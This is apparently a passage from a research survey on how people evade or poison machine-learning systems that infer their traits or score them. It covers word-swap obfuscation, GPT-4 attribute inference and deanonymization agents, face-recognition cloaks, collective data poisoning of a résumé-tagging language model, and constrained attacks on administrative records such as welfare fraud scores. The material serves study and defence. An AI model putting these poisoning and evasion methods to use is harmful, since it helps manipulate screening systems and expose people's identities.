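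In the model, Waze starts diverting drivers once the highway stretch takes more than four minutes, which corresponds to about 31 miles per hour. By adding up to 25% to the time a street takes, the town can keep drivers out until the highway slows to 26 miles per hour. Adding up to 75% keeps them out until it slows to 19 miles per hour. Residents' own journeys also take longer, the traffic probably goes to some other town, and speed bumps can't keep drivers out once the highway comes to a halt.

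Leonia's plan works because the app depends on travel times that the town controls. Kulynych and colleagues think such tools fail where a system tracks people continuously through many channels. To fool such a system, someone would have to create a complete false version of themselves that is consistent in every channel.

### Changing a few words

Writing is harder to alter than ratings because the altered text must keep its meaning. *Adversary for Social Good* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2023) presents Adv4SG, a tool for disguising traits in tweets and blog posts. It trains a surrogate to guess a trait from text and ranks the words by how strongly the guess depends on them. For each important word, it collects up to eight replacements, which are either words with a similar meaning that fit the sentence or small misspellings such as "l@ck" for "lack". It then produces a set of altered versions, keeps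 the one that brings the surrogate closest to a wrong answer, combines and alters the better ones further, and repeats until the surrogate guesses wrong. It may change at most a quarter of the words.

In one tweet, replacing "queso" with "cheese" changed the guess about the author's home from the American South (77% confidence) to the Northeast (62%). In another, replacing "awesome" with "amazing" and "check" with "chechk" changed the guess about the author's sex from male to female.

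| Trait | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy on altered text | Average length in words | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home region, tweets (four regions) | 47.8% | 2.2% | 31 | 1.8 |
| Sex, tweets | 62.3% | 18.4% | 15 | 1.4 |
| Sex, blog posts | 69.2% | 9.7% | 51 | 2.9 |
| Age group, blog posts (teenager or adult) | 72.9% | 13.7% | 61 | 5.2 |

These figures are for a model identical to the surrogate. Between 31% and 77% of the altered texts still worked on other types of small neural network, depending on the pair of models and the trait. Adversarial training hardly helped the observer, although Li and colleagues suspect that their inference model was too weak to benefit much. They also point out that the tool needs to know the author's real trait before it can move the observer's guess away from it.

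A classifier with very low accuracy can still reveal a trait. The blog data has only two values for sex, so an observer who knew that the bloggers used Adv4SG, and whose model behaved like the surrogate, could reverse every answer and be right about 90% of the time, compared with 69% on the original posts. AttriGuard's random draw avoids this problem because a wrong guess doesn't reveal the right answer.

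### Models that infer traits from meaning

The networks in Li and colleagues' tests had to learn each trait from thousands of labelled posts. A large language model needs no such training, so an observer can paste in someone's posts and ask about their traits. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked it to infer eight traits, including location, age, sex, occupation and income. Its first guess matched the researchers' labels 85.5% of the time.

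The researchers made those labels themselves by reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine, so the figure measures how closely GPT-4 matches a careful human reader, not how often it was right about the people who wrote the profiles. But GPT-4 did the work at about a hundredth of the cost, which is the bigger change for anyone who relied on not being worth an investigator's time.

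The clues are often in what the text says. In one example, someone complains about always getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that they live in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Adv4SG is poorly suited to preventing this kind of inference because it has to preserve the text's meaning, which here reveals where the author lives. Misspellings that a small network treats as unknown words are also unlikely to work against a model that reads "chechk" as "check". Replacing "queso" with "cheese" might still help, since it removes a regional clue.

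This evidence is indirect because Staab and colleagues tested masking, not word swaps. They used a commercial Microsoft tool to blank out every place, date, age, organisation and similar detail it could find. GPT-4 still inferred location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%, even though the tool had removed the places it recognised. Masking reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points on the traits that labellers rated easiest to spot, which people had mostly stated outright, and by less than 8 points on those they rated hardest.

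Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, then used the same ability for protection. One language model guesses the author's traits and explains its reasoning. A second rewrites the passages that gave the author away, and the first tries again on the new text. On 426 Reddit profiles, the accuracy of GPT-4 as the final observer was:

- 86.7% on the original text
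- 66.3% after Microsoft's tool
- 45.3% after three rounds of rewriting
- 41.6% after five rounds

The feedback matters, because a model that rewrote the text without seeing the guesses did worse after five rounds than the full method did after two. Precise facts were easier to hide than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city 1.3% of the time and the right country 46% of the time. In a study, 50 participants judged 93% of the rewritten posts an acceptable substitute for the original, compared with 37% of the posts masked by Microsoft's tool.

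This kind of rewriting removes the evidence from the text, whereas an adversarial example relies on one model's mistake. Its protection should therefore hold up better when the model changes, and there is some support for this. When the freely available Llama 3.1 did the rewriting, it protected the text from GPT-4 nearly as well as GPT-4 itself did. The method comes with no guarantee against stronger observers or those with background knowledge, though. An observer can also guess correctly from statistics alone, since someone who writes about shades of lipstick is probably a woman, even if a model removes every mention of her sex.

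Later tools run into similar difficulties. *Anti-adversarial Learning* (2025) presents PromptObfus, which replaces sensitive words in a request before sending it to a chatbot on someone else's server. It stopped models from inferring traits that users had stated explicitly, but made them only about 25% less successful at inferring implied ones. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) counts an alteration as successful if it makes the observer's model guess wrongly or refuse to answer. Refusals are weak protection, because the observer can pick a model that doesn't refuse. In the 2023 tests by Staab and colleagues, models refused between 0% and 10.7% of requests, depending on which company made the model.

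### From a trait to a name

Hiding one's city or age is of limited use if the observer can work out who is writing. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents with web access a summary of a person's posts on the technology forum Hacker News and asked for the person's name. The researchers had removed names, links and account handles from the summaries. They could check the answers because all 338 people had linked to their LinkedIn page in their forum profile. The agents named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for most of the others. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

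People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying hard to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say that these profiles were much easier to identify than most. The summaries also kept employers, demographics and interests, which thorough rewriting would have blurred, so the result doesn't show whether the method of Staab and colleagues works. Still, the agents worked from a combination of small facts, none of which needs to be secret, so disguising only a city leaves the other facts available to them.

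The 25 wrong names also matter. If an agency matched anonymous posts to people at this rate, about one in ten of the names it produced would be wrong, and the people wrongly named could not have protected themselves by editing the posts. Lermen and colleagues hope that the rate of wrong guesses carries over to real use better than the rate of correct ones. They list government surveillance of dissidents, journalists and activists among the likely uses, and they are pessimistic about blocking it because each step on its own looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking.

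### When the observer is a government

In the experiments on ratings and posts, the person controlled the data, the observer saw no other data, and the surrogate model resembled the observer's model. These conditions may not hold for a government score.

The easiest condition to check is whether people control the data used to score them. They had no such control over the Hurricane Score's inputs or, today, over a welfare office's files. The closest government counterpart to these experiments is officials reading visa applicants' social media accounts, because applicants write their own posts. But their friends also write about them, and rewording a post doesn't change copies that someone has already collected. App stores also keep internal records of which apps a person installed, so an agency that obtained those records could ignore the public ratings.

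The second condition probably fails more often, because a government can look up most of the traits in these experiments. An immigration agency has little reason to infer an applicant's age, sex or city from their posts when the application form asks for them, and a system such as ImmigrationOS has other sources anyway. Disguise is more useful for traits that are often missing from files, such as politics, religion or sexuality, but the tests cover these least. Jia and Gong hid users' cities, Li and colleagues hid region, sex and age group, and Staab and colleagues leave traits such as mental health and sexual preferences to future research.

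The third condition depends on what the agency wants to predict. AttriGuard can train a good surrogate because plenty of people publish their city alongside their ratings, and the observer learns from the same kind of people. Nobody publishes a list of who absconded from immigration supervision, with the details ICE officers entered about them. So a scored person could build a surrogate that predicts whether someone lives in Detroit, but hardly one that predicts whether someone is likely to abscond. They are better placed when an agency reads posts with a commercial language model, because they may be able to test their own text on the same model. They still wouldn't know what instructions the agency gives the model or what other files it receives.

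AttriGuard counts any wrong city as a success because it aims to keep the observer guessing. Someone facing a government risk score needs a lower score, and a random city could raise it. Under rules like those planned for ETIAS, which may use city of residence as a risk indicator, a random city could move a harmless person into a group that the agency singles out for checks. The tool could give such cities a very small target probability, but the user would first have to know which cities the agency considers risky.

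## Altering the data a model learns from

Poisoning changes the data used to train a model, whereas AttriGuard and the text-rewriting tools change the input to a finished one. Most attempts to protect people by poisoning involve photographs of faces, because companies copy them from the web in bulk. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) cites a press report that Clearview AI, whose customers include police forces, had collected more than 3 billion of them by early 2020.

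### How a cloaked photo misleads a face search

A typical face search system uses a neural network called a feature extractor to turn each photo of a face into a list of a few hundred numbers, rather than having a separate class for each person. The network is trained to produce similar lists for photos of the same person. The operator stores the lists for named photos. Given a new photo, for example from a street camera, the system computes its list and returns the names with the closest stored lists. Adding someone to the system requires only a few named photos and no further training. Researchers in this field count altering those photos as poisoning too.

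Shan and colleagues built Fawkes, a program that adds a faint pattern, or cloak, to a person's photos before they post them. The program has its own feature extractor Φ, which serves as a surrogate for the operator's. It picks another person who looks very different, pairs each of the user's photos x with a photo x_T of that other person, and solves:

minimise distance( Φ(x_T), Φ(x ⊕ δ) ) such that |δ| < ρ

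Here δ is the cloak, x ⊕ δ is the cloaked photo, |δ| measures how noticeable the change is, and ρ is the limit on |δ|. In the paper's example, the program alters photos of the actress Gwyneth Paltrow so that their features move towards those of the actor Patrick Dempsey. People still see Paltrow, but the system stores features like Dempsey's under her name. An ordinary picture of her then doesn't match what is stored under her name, and the system returns somebody else's name. Paltrow doesn't have to wear anything special, unlike someone who relies on adversarial glasses.

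Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time regardless of how the operator trained its model, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. It works only if users cloak most of the photos of themselves online, and the researchers concede that people rarely control the pictures posted by friends, employers or the media. A successful cloak can also cause the system to identify the user as another real person, which can send police to the wrong person's door if they run the search.

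LowKey, a rival tool from Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), pushes the altered photo's features as far as possible from the original's, without aiming at another person. It does this against four feature extractors at once so that the alteration is more likely to work on other models. It also requires the alteration to work after the photo is blurred, and it penalizes visible changes. Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on a standard collection of celebrity photos. They altered the stored photos of 100 people and searched for them using unaltered photos. For the Amazon test, they also added a million photos of strangers.

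| Stored photos | Amazon: right name came first | Amazon: right name in the first 50 | Microsoft: right name came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93.7% | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Altered by Fawkes | 77.5% | 94.9% | 74.2% |
| Altered by LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

The middle column matters most for policing, because investigators often work from a list of candidates. By that measure, Fawkes gave almost no protection. Cherepanova and colleagues think Fawkes did better in the original tests partly because Shan and colleagues tested the commercial services with only 50 stored images.

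Neither tool changes photos that an operator already has. In *FoggySight*, Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno (2020) proposed that volunteers post decoy photos of themselves, altered so that the features resemble those of the person who wants protection. A search for that person then returns the decoys ahead of the older, unaltered photos. If the volunteers have the operator's model, they need two to four decoys for every unaltered photo. Without it, they need more decoys and heavier alterations, but with the right settings they cut identification by Microsoft's service to under 10%. The drawback is that the volunteers turn up in searches for someone else.

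### Testing the tools against operators who respond

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the operator takes countermeasures against altered photos. The researchers used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each run, one celebrity played the user of a protection tool. The researchers altered 70% of that person's pictures to represent photos posted online and left the other 30% unaltered to represent new photos from cameras. The system also stored unaltered pictures of the other 529 people and gave each new photo the name of its closest match. The researchers ran every test 20 times with different celebrities and averaged the results.

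The tools worked against WebFace, an ordinary feature extractor. The system misidentified protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool, compared with 8% for unprotected people.

The researchers then tested what happens when the operator adapts. Fawkes and LowKey are public, so anybody can run photos through them. The researchers altered pictures of up to 265 of the celebrities this way, and trained WebFace further on the altered and original pictures together, so that it learned to put both versions of a person under the same name. On people outside that group, the error rate was then no higher for users of the tools than for everyone else, so the tools no longer protected them. This retraining is much easier than the adversarial training described earlier, because the operator needs to resist only alterations that users have already made.

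A third operator knows nothing about the tools and simply waits for better models:

| Feature extractor | Fawkes, July 2020 version | Fawkes, April 2021 version | LowKey, January 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | protects | protects | protects |
| Celeb1M | fails | protects (100% errors) | protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | fails | fails | protects |
| CLIP, adjusted for faces (January 2021) | fails | fails | mostly fails (16% errors) |
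| WebFace, trained further on altered photos | fails | fails | fails |

The first version of Fawkes worked only against WebFace, the model it used as its surrogate. The second version used Celeb1M as its surrogate and also worked against several other models of the time, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month before that version. LowKey worked until the researchers adapted CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI. Even then it gave a little protection, since the adapted CLIP made errors on about 8% of unaltered photos and about 16% of those altered by LowKey.

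Hardening a model usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered photos, so an operator might hesitate to switch to a resistant one. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this loss by running the most accurate model, MagFace, first and using the resistant model only when MagFace was unsure. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photos were run through both models. The combination was at least as accurate as MagFace alone and kept most of the resistance.

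Altered photos were also easy to spot. A small classifier trained on pictures of 25 people detected altered pictures of 20 others with 99.8% precision and 99.8% recall, so it almost never flagged an unaltered picture or missed an altered one. A classifier trained only on Fawkes pictures also detected LowKey's, but one trained on LowKey's missed more than half of Fawkes's. An operator can use such a detector to throw out the altered photos and keep any unaltered ones. One unaltered picture among the altered ones was enough to weaken the protection considerably.

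### Why there may be no arms race

It's natural to expect the two sides to take turns, with a better cloak after each better model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that this can't happen here, because the operator keeps the old photos. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A user posts altered photos, and the operator copies them.
2. Some time later, the operator obtains a model that resists the alterations in those copies.
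3. The user switches to a newer tool, but it affects only photos posted from then on.
4. The operator ignores the new photos and identifies the user from the old ones.

The last step works because faces change slowly, and a system can match someone at 30 to pictures taken at 20. An alteration therefore has to work against every model built over the next decade or so. The operator can also see what the user did before responding, but the user usually can't find out whether the alteration worked.

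Their experiments support the third step. When half of a person's photos carried the 2020 cloak and half the stronger 2021 one, Celeb1M misidentified that person only 6% of the time, compared with 100% when every photo carried the 2021 cloak. The second step depends on progress in image recognition, which they tested with photographs of objects. They altered the pictures so that four leading classifiers from 2015 failed completely, then ran later classifiers that had not been trained on such alterations on the same pictures. A model from December 2015 classified 8% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 76% of the originals. A model from October 2020 classified 57% correctly, compared with 83% of the originals.

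That is still a loss of 26 percentage points after five years, so the alterations became less effective but not useless. The 530 celebrities are also a small and tidy collection, whereas a real operator would have to find one face among millions. But the researchers counted only the first name returned, which makes the alterations look more effective. Their main claim doesn't depend on these details. If the operator keeps old photos and models keep improving, a cloak will eventually fail, and the user won't know when.

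A temporary cloak could still help the few people who only need to go unrecognised for a few months and have no unaltered photos online. But an operator can also use only photos from before the first cloaking tools came out, and then even a perfect cloak would not protect anyone who already had photos online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry more about people who end up worse off because they trust the tool and upload altered photos when they would otherwise have posted nothing. By April 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. The researchers conclude that only legislation can help.

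If each user's alteration depended on a secret random choice, training on one person's altered photos might not help the operator with another's, though this remains an open question. No existing tool used such randomness, and it wouldn't stop an operator who waits for a better model.

### What has happened since

The clearest later evidence comes from art, where such tools have far more users. Glaze and NightShade add patterns to digital pictures to stop image generators from learning an artist's style, and people had downloaded the two tools almost nine million times by mid-2025, according to the University of Cambridge. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) countered them in roughly the way the adaptive operator had countered Fawkes. The researchers used the public tools to produce altered pictures, then trained a model on the patterns to detect and remove them. The model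 detected 99.98% of the pictures that NightShade had altered and flagged no unaltered ones.

A year later, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) showed in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...* that general image-editing models could remove protective patterns without any knowledge of how they were made. This worked in all eight of their case studies, which covered six protection schemes, and did better than specialised removal methods in the four case studies that compared the two. Larger and newer models removed the patterns more thoroughly. For two of the schemes, the researchers tried to design patterns that would survive removal, but failed. None of the eight cases involved a cloak against face recognition, though one involved a pattern that protects face photos from manipulation.

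Protection for portraits also seems fragile. *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026) tests patterns meant to prevent the manipulation of faces and finds that lowering a photo's resolution is enough to defeat most of them. Social media sites routinely shrink photos, so a user could lose the protection without anyone trying to remove it.

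*Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) describes a face cloak trained against a simulated opponent that tries to restore the original photo. In the paper's own tests, it resists restoration better than earlier cloaks, but the paper presents it as an extension of existing cloaks, not a general solution. Restoration methods developed later will be a harder test.

*Adversarial Attacks for Good*, a survey by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), lists more than 40 ways to protect a face from unwanted recognition or analysis. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues because every generation of models has had the same underlying weakness, which new tools can keep exploiting. Both views can be right, since a new tool can fool current models, but a photo altered in 2021 keeps that alteration even as models change. Zhang and colleagues also report that researchers have tested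 most protections only against opponents who adapt weakly or not at all, and that there is little evidence from outside the laboratory.

### What a group can teach a model

A cloak affects only how a system treats one person. A single record barely changes a model that learns from a whole population, so changing how the model treats everybody takes a group. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) works out how large that group must be. The paper considers freelancers and other people who depend on online platforms, and uses the term algorithmic collective action for coordinated changes that a group's members make to their own data.

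Suppose the members make up a share α of everybody in the training data. They agree on a signal, a change g that each of them makes to their own features x, and on a label y\* that they want the model to connect with it. In a pile of job applications, the signal might be an unusual formatting mark and the label might be "highly qualified". In the simplest version, each member adds the signal and also changes their own label to y\*. The group's success is the chance that, after training, an ordinary person who adds the signal gets the label:

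S(α) = Pr[ f(g(x)) = y\* ]

where f is the trained model. Hardt and colleagues proved a lower bound on it. They revised the role of ε in 2024, and this is the form that Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) give in *Sync or Sink*:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α) ÷ α] · ξ · [(1 − ε)Δ + ε] ÷ (1 − 2ε)

The three other quantities are:

- ξ, the share of the ordinary population whose data already look as if they carried the signal. A distinctive signal has a small ξ.
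- Δ, the head start of the competing label. Among ordinary records that look like this, it is the largest gap between the probability of the likeliest label and that of y\*.
- ε, the model's distance from the optimum. At ε = 0, the model always gives the likeliest label for the data it learned from. At larger values, its answers would be optimal only for somewhat different data.

In the proof for ε = 0, the group contributes examples of each altered record that all have the label y\*, in proportion to α times how often the record occurs within the group. Ordinary people's examples of that record can favor another label over y\* by at most (1 − α) · Δ times how often it occurs among ordinary people. The model gives the label y\* wherever the group's contribution is larger than that amount. Adding up the records where it isn't gives the term subtracted from 1.

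With Δ at 0.5, the formula gives these guarantees:

| Group's share of the data (α) | Ordinary records that already carry the signal (ξ) | Distance from optimum (ε) | Success at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | about 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3 | 84% |

Making the signal ten times as common reduces the group's influence about as much as losing nine-tenths of its members. The last two rows show that a small group can influence a well-trained model more easily than a sloppy one, which is awkward for the operator.

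People often can't change their own label. Hardt and colleagues therefore also considered a group in which only those who already have the label y\* add the signal. For an optimal model, the guarantee becomes:

S(α) ≥ 1 − (1 − p) · ξ ÷ (p · α)

where p is the smallest probability of the label y\* for any kind of record. If p is 0.1, a group of 1% needs a signal that occurs in about 1 in 10,000 ordinary records to be sure of 91% success. With a signal that occurs in 1 in 1,000, the guarantee drops to 10%.

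They tested both versions on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. A language model learned to tag each résumé with skills from a list of ten, such as web developer. The members put an unusual small dash after every twentieth word. When they could also change the labels, they controlled the model's output by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés, less than 0.5%. When they could change only the text, about 10% of the résumés with the desired tag had to carry the dash, or 1% to 5% of all résumés, depending on how common the tag was. The model then included the tag among its predictions, but did not reliably rank it first. Changing the spacing of the dashes had little effect.

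A group can also try to stop a model from using a particular feature, such as nationality. Its members keep their features unchanged and give themselves the label that would be most likely if their nationality were unknown. If the label depends only weakly on nationality once the other features are taken into account, a modest group is enough. But to work out those labels, the members need to know a good deal about the whole population, which they can estimate only by pooling their data.

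### Getting a group to hold together

Anyone who learns the signal can use it, including people who didn't help plant it. If taking part carries a burden c, and outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit, then joining is worthwhile only when the group's success rate S(α) exceeds c ÷ (1 − γ). If c is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, nobody acting in their own interest joins until the group already succeeds 40% of the time, so someone has to compensate the early members.

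Members also make mistakes. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé experiment with some members using the wrong character or putting it in the wrong places. In the worst cases, success fell from nearly 100% to under 60%. A group that made up 0.25% of the data, with 10% of its members making mistakes, did better than a group that made up 0.5%, with 40% making mistakes. Their version of the bound adds a term for members who make mistakes, which also covers a rival group or infiltrators.

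Several groups may well target the same model. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) gives a framework for two groups with different goals. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) adds theory in which the outcome depends on the groups' sizes and how well their aims agree, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) continues that work.

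Another difficulty is that members have to act before they know whether the plan will work. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives guarantees that a group can calculate in advance from its own data, on the grounds that altering data can expose members to risk. That concern is far more serious when the data go to a government. Operators can also weaken a group's effect unintentionally. Some train their models with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence, and *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies collective action under that condition.

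### What carries over to a government agency

Cloaks were designed to counter an operator that has to collect faces from the web, and Shan and colleagues assume that it has no direct access to the user's own pictures. Governments take or require photographs for passports, visas and driving licences, and an agency that searches those doesn't need anyone's social media pictures. A cloak could matter only when police turn to a company like Clearview AI, and then all the problems above apply.

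Collective action needs members whose data end up in the training set with a suitable label. Kulynych and colleagues give an example where that is realistic. A bank uses a model to predict whether applicants will repay, and wrongly rejects some who would. The researchers used a program to find which loans would do most to correct this if added to the training data. It retrains the model with each candidate loan and keeps the loans that help most. Since the label records whether someone repaid, people can produce the right label honestly by borrowing and paying back.

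A fraud model's labels come from the agency's investigators. Claimants can't write "no fraud found" in their own files, so they can't use the stronger version of the strategy. Only people whose files already carry that label can use the weaker version, and who they are depends on how the agency builds its training set. If it uses only investigated cases, members can't choose to take part, because the agency picks whom to investigate. If it also counts uninvestigated people as honest, most claimants already have the right label.

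In that second situation, a small group could in theory have a large effect. Suppose 10 people in the data share a rare combination of answers and investigators found fraud in 3 of them. A model that can single out this combination learns a risk of 30%. If 100 honest claimants adopt the same combination, the risk falls to 3 in 110, or 2.7%, close to the 2% average in the earlier example. The bound of Hardt and colleagues doesn't settle this case because it concerns the most likely label. With so little fraud, that label is already "no fraud" for nearly everyone, and the agency flags people by ranking their scores.

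Finding the combination is difficult. People can't add a meaningless dash to a benefits file as they can to a résumé, so the signal would have to be a real circumstance that 100 people could take on together and still have at their next review. They would also need to learn which combinations the model treats as risky, and then wait for the agency to retrain it, which Rotterdam did once a year.

If a group did manage it, the effect could last longer than its members intended. Lower scores would lead to fewer investigations of people with that combination, so investigators would find less fraud among them, and a model trained on those results would score the combination even lower. Only investigations of people chosen at random would correct this. Until then, offenders could also get low scores by adopting the combination.

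*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) describes a method that works without the model being retrained. Members of a group pool their access to the model, train a surrogate on its outputs, and work out one alteration that each of them can add to their own inputs. This is similar to the advice centre that pools its clients' decisions, but the method assumes that people can query the model freely, which they can't do with a government risk score.

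Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a person is better off with evasion than with poisoning, because the operator has to commit to a model first and the person can then adapt to it. The person can lose that advantage if the input is used again. If a visa applicant rewrites old posts to suit this year's screening software, the agency can keep a copy and run next year's software on it.

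## Altering an administrative record that must stay valid

A photograph, a set of app ratings or a blog post can still look ordinary after many small changes. The Hurricane Score, Rotterdam's welfare model and the ETIAS rules instead use a row of facts about a person, and most arbitrary changes to that row produce a record that couldn't describe anyone.

An administrative record usually has too few fields to spread a change thinly across them. The fields also hold different types of data, including whole numbers, sums of money, and choices from a list, such as marital status. Some fields record facts that nobody can alter, such as a date of birth. Others must agree with each other, such as household size and the number of people listed. People other than the claimant fill in much of the record. For example, a caseworker records a missed appointment, and a tax office may supply last year's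 earnings.

### Three kinds of constraint

Researchers call data of this kind tabular, and they call the rules that a valid row must obey constraints. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies and sorted the constraints into three kinds:

- Mutability constraints state which fields may change. Blood group and date of birth may not.
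- Structural constraints state which values a field can hold. An age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and a yes/no field has to contain yes or no.
- Relations between fields state which values must fit together. Total debt, for example, has to equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt.

The search for an adversarial example then gets an extra condition. Let Ω be the list of constraints and ε the largest change allowed. The task is to find a change d such that:

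F(x + d) ≠ F(x), ‖d‖ ≤ ε, and x + d satisfies Ω

An invented benefits record shows what happens without Ω. A one-step gradient search moves each of seven fields by a tenth of its range, in whichever direction lowers the risk score:

| Field | Range | Real record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 68 | 34 | 39 |
| Adults in household | 1 to 5 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Children in household | 0 to 8 | 2 | 1.2 |
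| Household size | 1 to 13 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Lives with a partner (0 = no, 1 = yes) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Months on benefit | 0 to 240 | 26 | 2 |
| Missed appointments in the past year | 0 to 10 | 3 | 2 |

The altered record adds five years to the claimant's age, takes two years off the time on benefit, and lists 0.1 partners. Rounding gives one adult and one child in a household of four, which satisfies the structural constraints, but the household fields still contradict each other. Setting household size to two fixes that. The record is now valid, but it describes a 39-year-old with one child, and the claimant is 34 and has two. Only a mutability constraint rules this out. If the search cannot change age, household or time on benefit, the only field left is missed appointments, which the caseworker fills in.

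### How often standard methods change race or sex

Real experiments have produced records like this too. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) applied methods designed for images to tabular records, with no constraints. One of its datasets, COMPAS, describes people whom US criminal courts had assessed for the risk of reoffending. One attack changed an 80-year-old Caucasian man with no prior offences into an 18-year-old Native American man with 38, but left his age group at "Greater than 45". It also moved him from "Medium-Low" to "High" risk, because the method looks for any wrong prediction, including one that harms the person.

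The method in that case was DeepFool, which treats the model as linear near the record and steps just across the nearest boundary between two answers. He and colleagues counted how often it altered facts that should stay fixed, in COMPAS and in Adult, a set of census records used to predict who has a high income:

| Dataset and model | Records altered | Race changed | Sex changed | Marital status changed |
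|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network | 6,513 | 648 | 345 | 1,096 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 6,513 | 17 | 16 | 472 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 1,443 | 16 | 36 | not counted |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 1,443 | 8 | 0 | not counted |

Three other methods, among them the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent, never changed race or sex, but that doesn't mean they respect mutability. The software stores race as a separate yes/no column for each category, and He and colleagues found that these methods can't switch a person from one column to another. For the two gradient methods, this is probably because no value can change by more than 0.3. "Caucasian" can fall from 1 to 0.7 and another race can rise from 0 to 0.3, which leaves "Caucasian" the largest. With a looser limit or a different way of storing race, the same methods might well change it.

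### A search that keeps the record valid

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build the constraints into the search. Their method runs a fast gradient search first and a slower evolutionary search on the records where that fails. The gradient search looks for the record that maximises:

L(x, y) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

L is the model's loss, and the sum runs over every constraint ω in Ω. The penalty is zero if the record satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. In the invented record, the penalty for the household rule could be 1.6, the gap between the stated size of 4.2 and the 2.6 people listed.

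An earlier method used the same formula and rarely succeeded, so Simonetto and colleagues changed how the search moves:

1. After each step, it overwrites any field whose value a constraint fixes exactly. Household size would become adults plus children.
2. It halves the step size when progress stalls, instead of following a fixed timetable.
3. Each step continues partly in the direction of the previous one.
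4. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the original is surrounded by invalid records.

The overwriting mattered most for loan records. Without it, one network still classified 30.4% of the altered loans correctly, compared with 6.3% with it.

The evolutionary search, MOEVA, doesn't need a gradient. In each of 100 rounds, it generates 100 new variants of the record and keeps the most promising for the next round.

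Simonetto and colleagues tested the combination on four datasets, using five types of neural network on each. They altered only records that the model is meant to flag, such as unpaid loans, and counted any invalid result as a failure. In the loan data from the company Lending Club, they treated 19 of the 47 fields as fixed because the lender controls them.

| Records | Relations between fields | Caught when unaltered (average) | Caught after alteration, for each of the five networks |
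|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid loans | 10 | 68% | 0%, 0.4%, 2%, 8%, 54% |
| Phishing web addresses | 14 | 93% | 9%, 11%, 11%, 50%, 58% |
| Intensive-care patients who died | 30 | 77% | 5%, 46%, 50%, 61%, 64% |
| Traffic from hijacked computers | 360 | 96% | 0%, 41%, 94%, 95%, 95% |

The constraints on the loan data therefore gave four of the five networks almost no protection. A lender who tested the same networks with the earlier gradient methods would have thought them safe, because those methods barely changed the catch rates.

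The computer traffic records were harder to alter successfully. The gradient search found no workable changes, and the evolutionary search failed against two of the networks. But a failed search doesn't prove that no feasible change exists. When Simonetto and colleagues gave the evolutionary search ten times as many rounds, two networks that had caught 94% and 41% of the altered records caught none.

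Adversarial training had erratic results. It helped some of the networks a great deal. One that had caught no altered loans caught 63% of them after the training, and did slightly better on unaltered loans. Another stopped catching unpaid loans altogether, even unaltered ones. An agency would notice this failure in routine testing and could pick another design, so hardening a model that uses records may reduce accuracy less than hardening an image classifier usually does.

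### Counting the cost of each change

*CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) measures the effort a valid change takes by how far each number moves, as a share of its field's range, and by how many fields change. Its system lets each number move by at most one-thirtieth of its range, then tries to change as few fields as possible. For an invented field, "months on benefit", that limit would be eight months.

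It also works out the relations between fields itself. In the other experiments researchers often write these by hand, which requires expert knowledge of each dataset. CaFA proceeds as follows:

1. Database software looks through the training records for combinations of facts that almost never occur together, and the system keeps about 5,000 of these as constraints. It tolerates exceptions, because real data contain mistakes.
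2. A gradient search takes steps in proportion to each field's range, rounds whole numbers, and always chooses exactly one category from a list.
3. The system gives each field a score, gᵢ × dᵢ ÷ Rᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient, dᵢ the change and Rᵢ the range. It restores the field with the lowest score to its original value, freezes it and searches again, up to 30 times.
4. A logic solver adjusts some of the fields, at most half of them, until the record satisfies every constraint.

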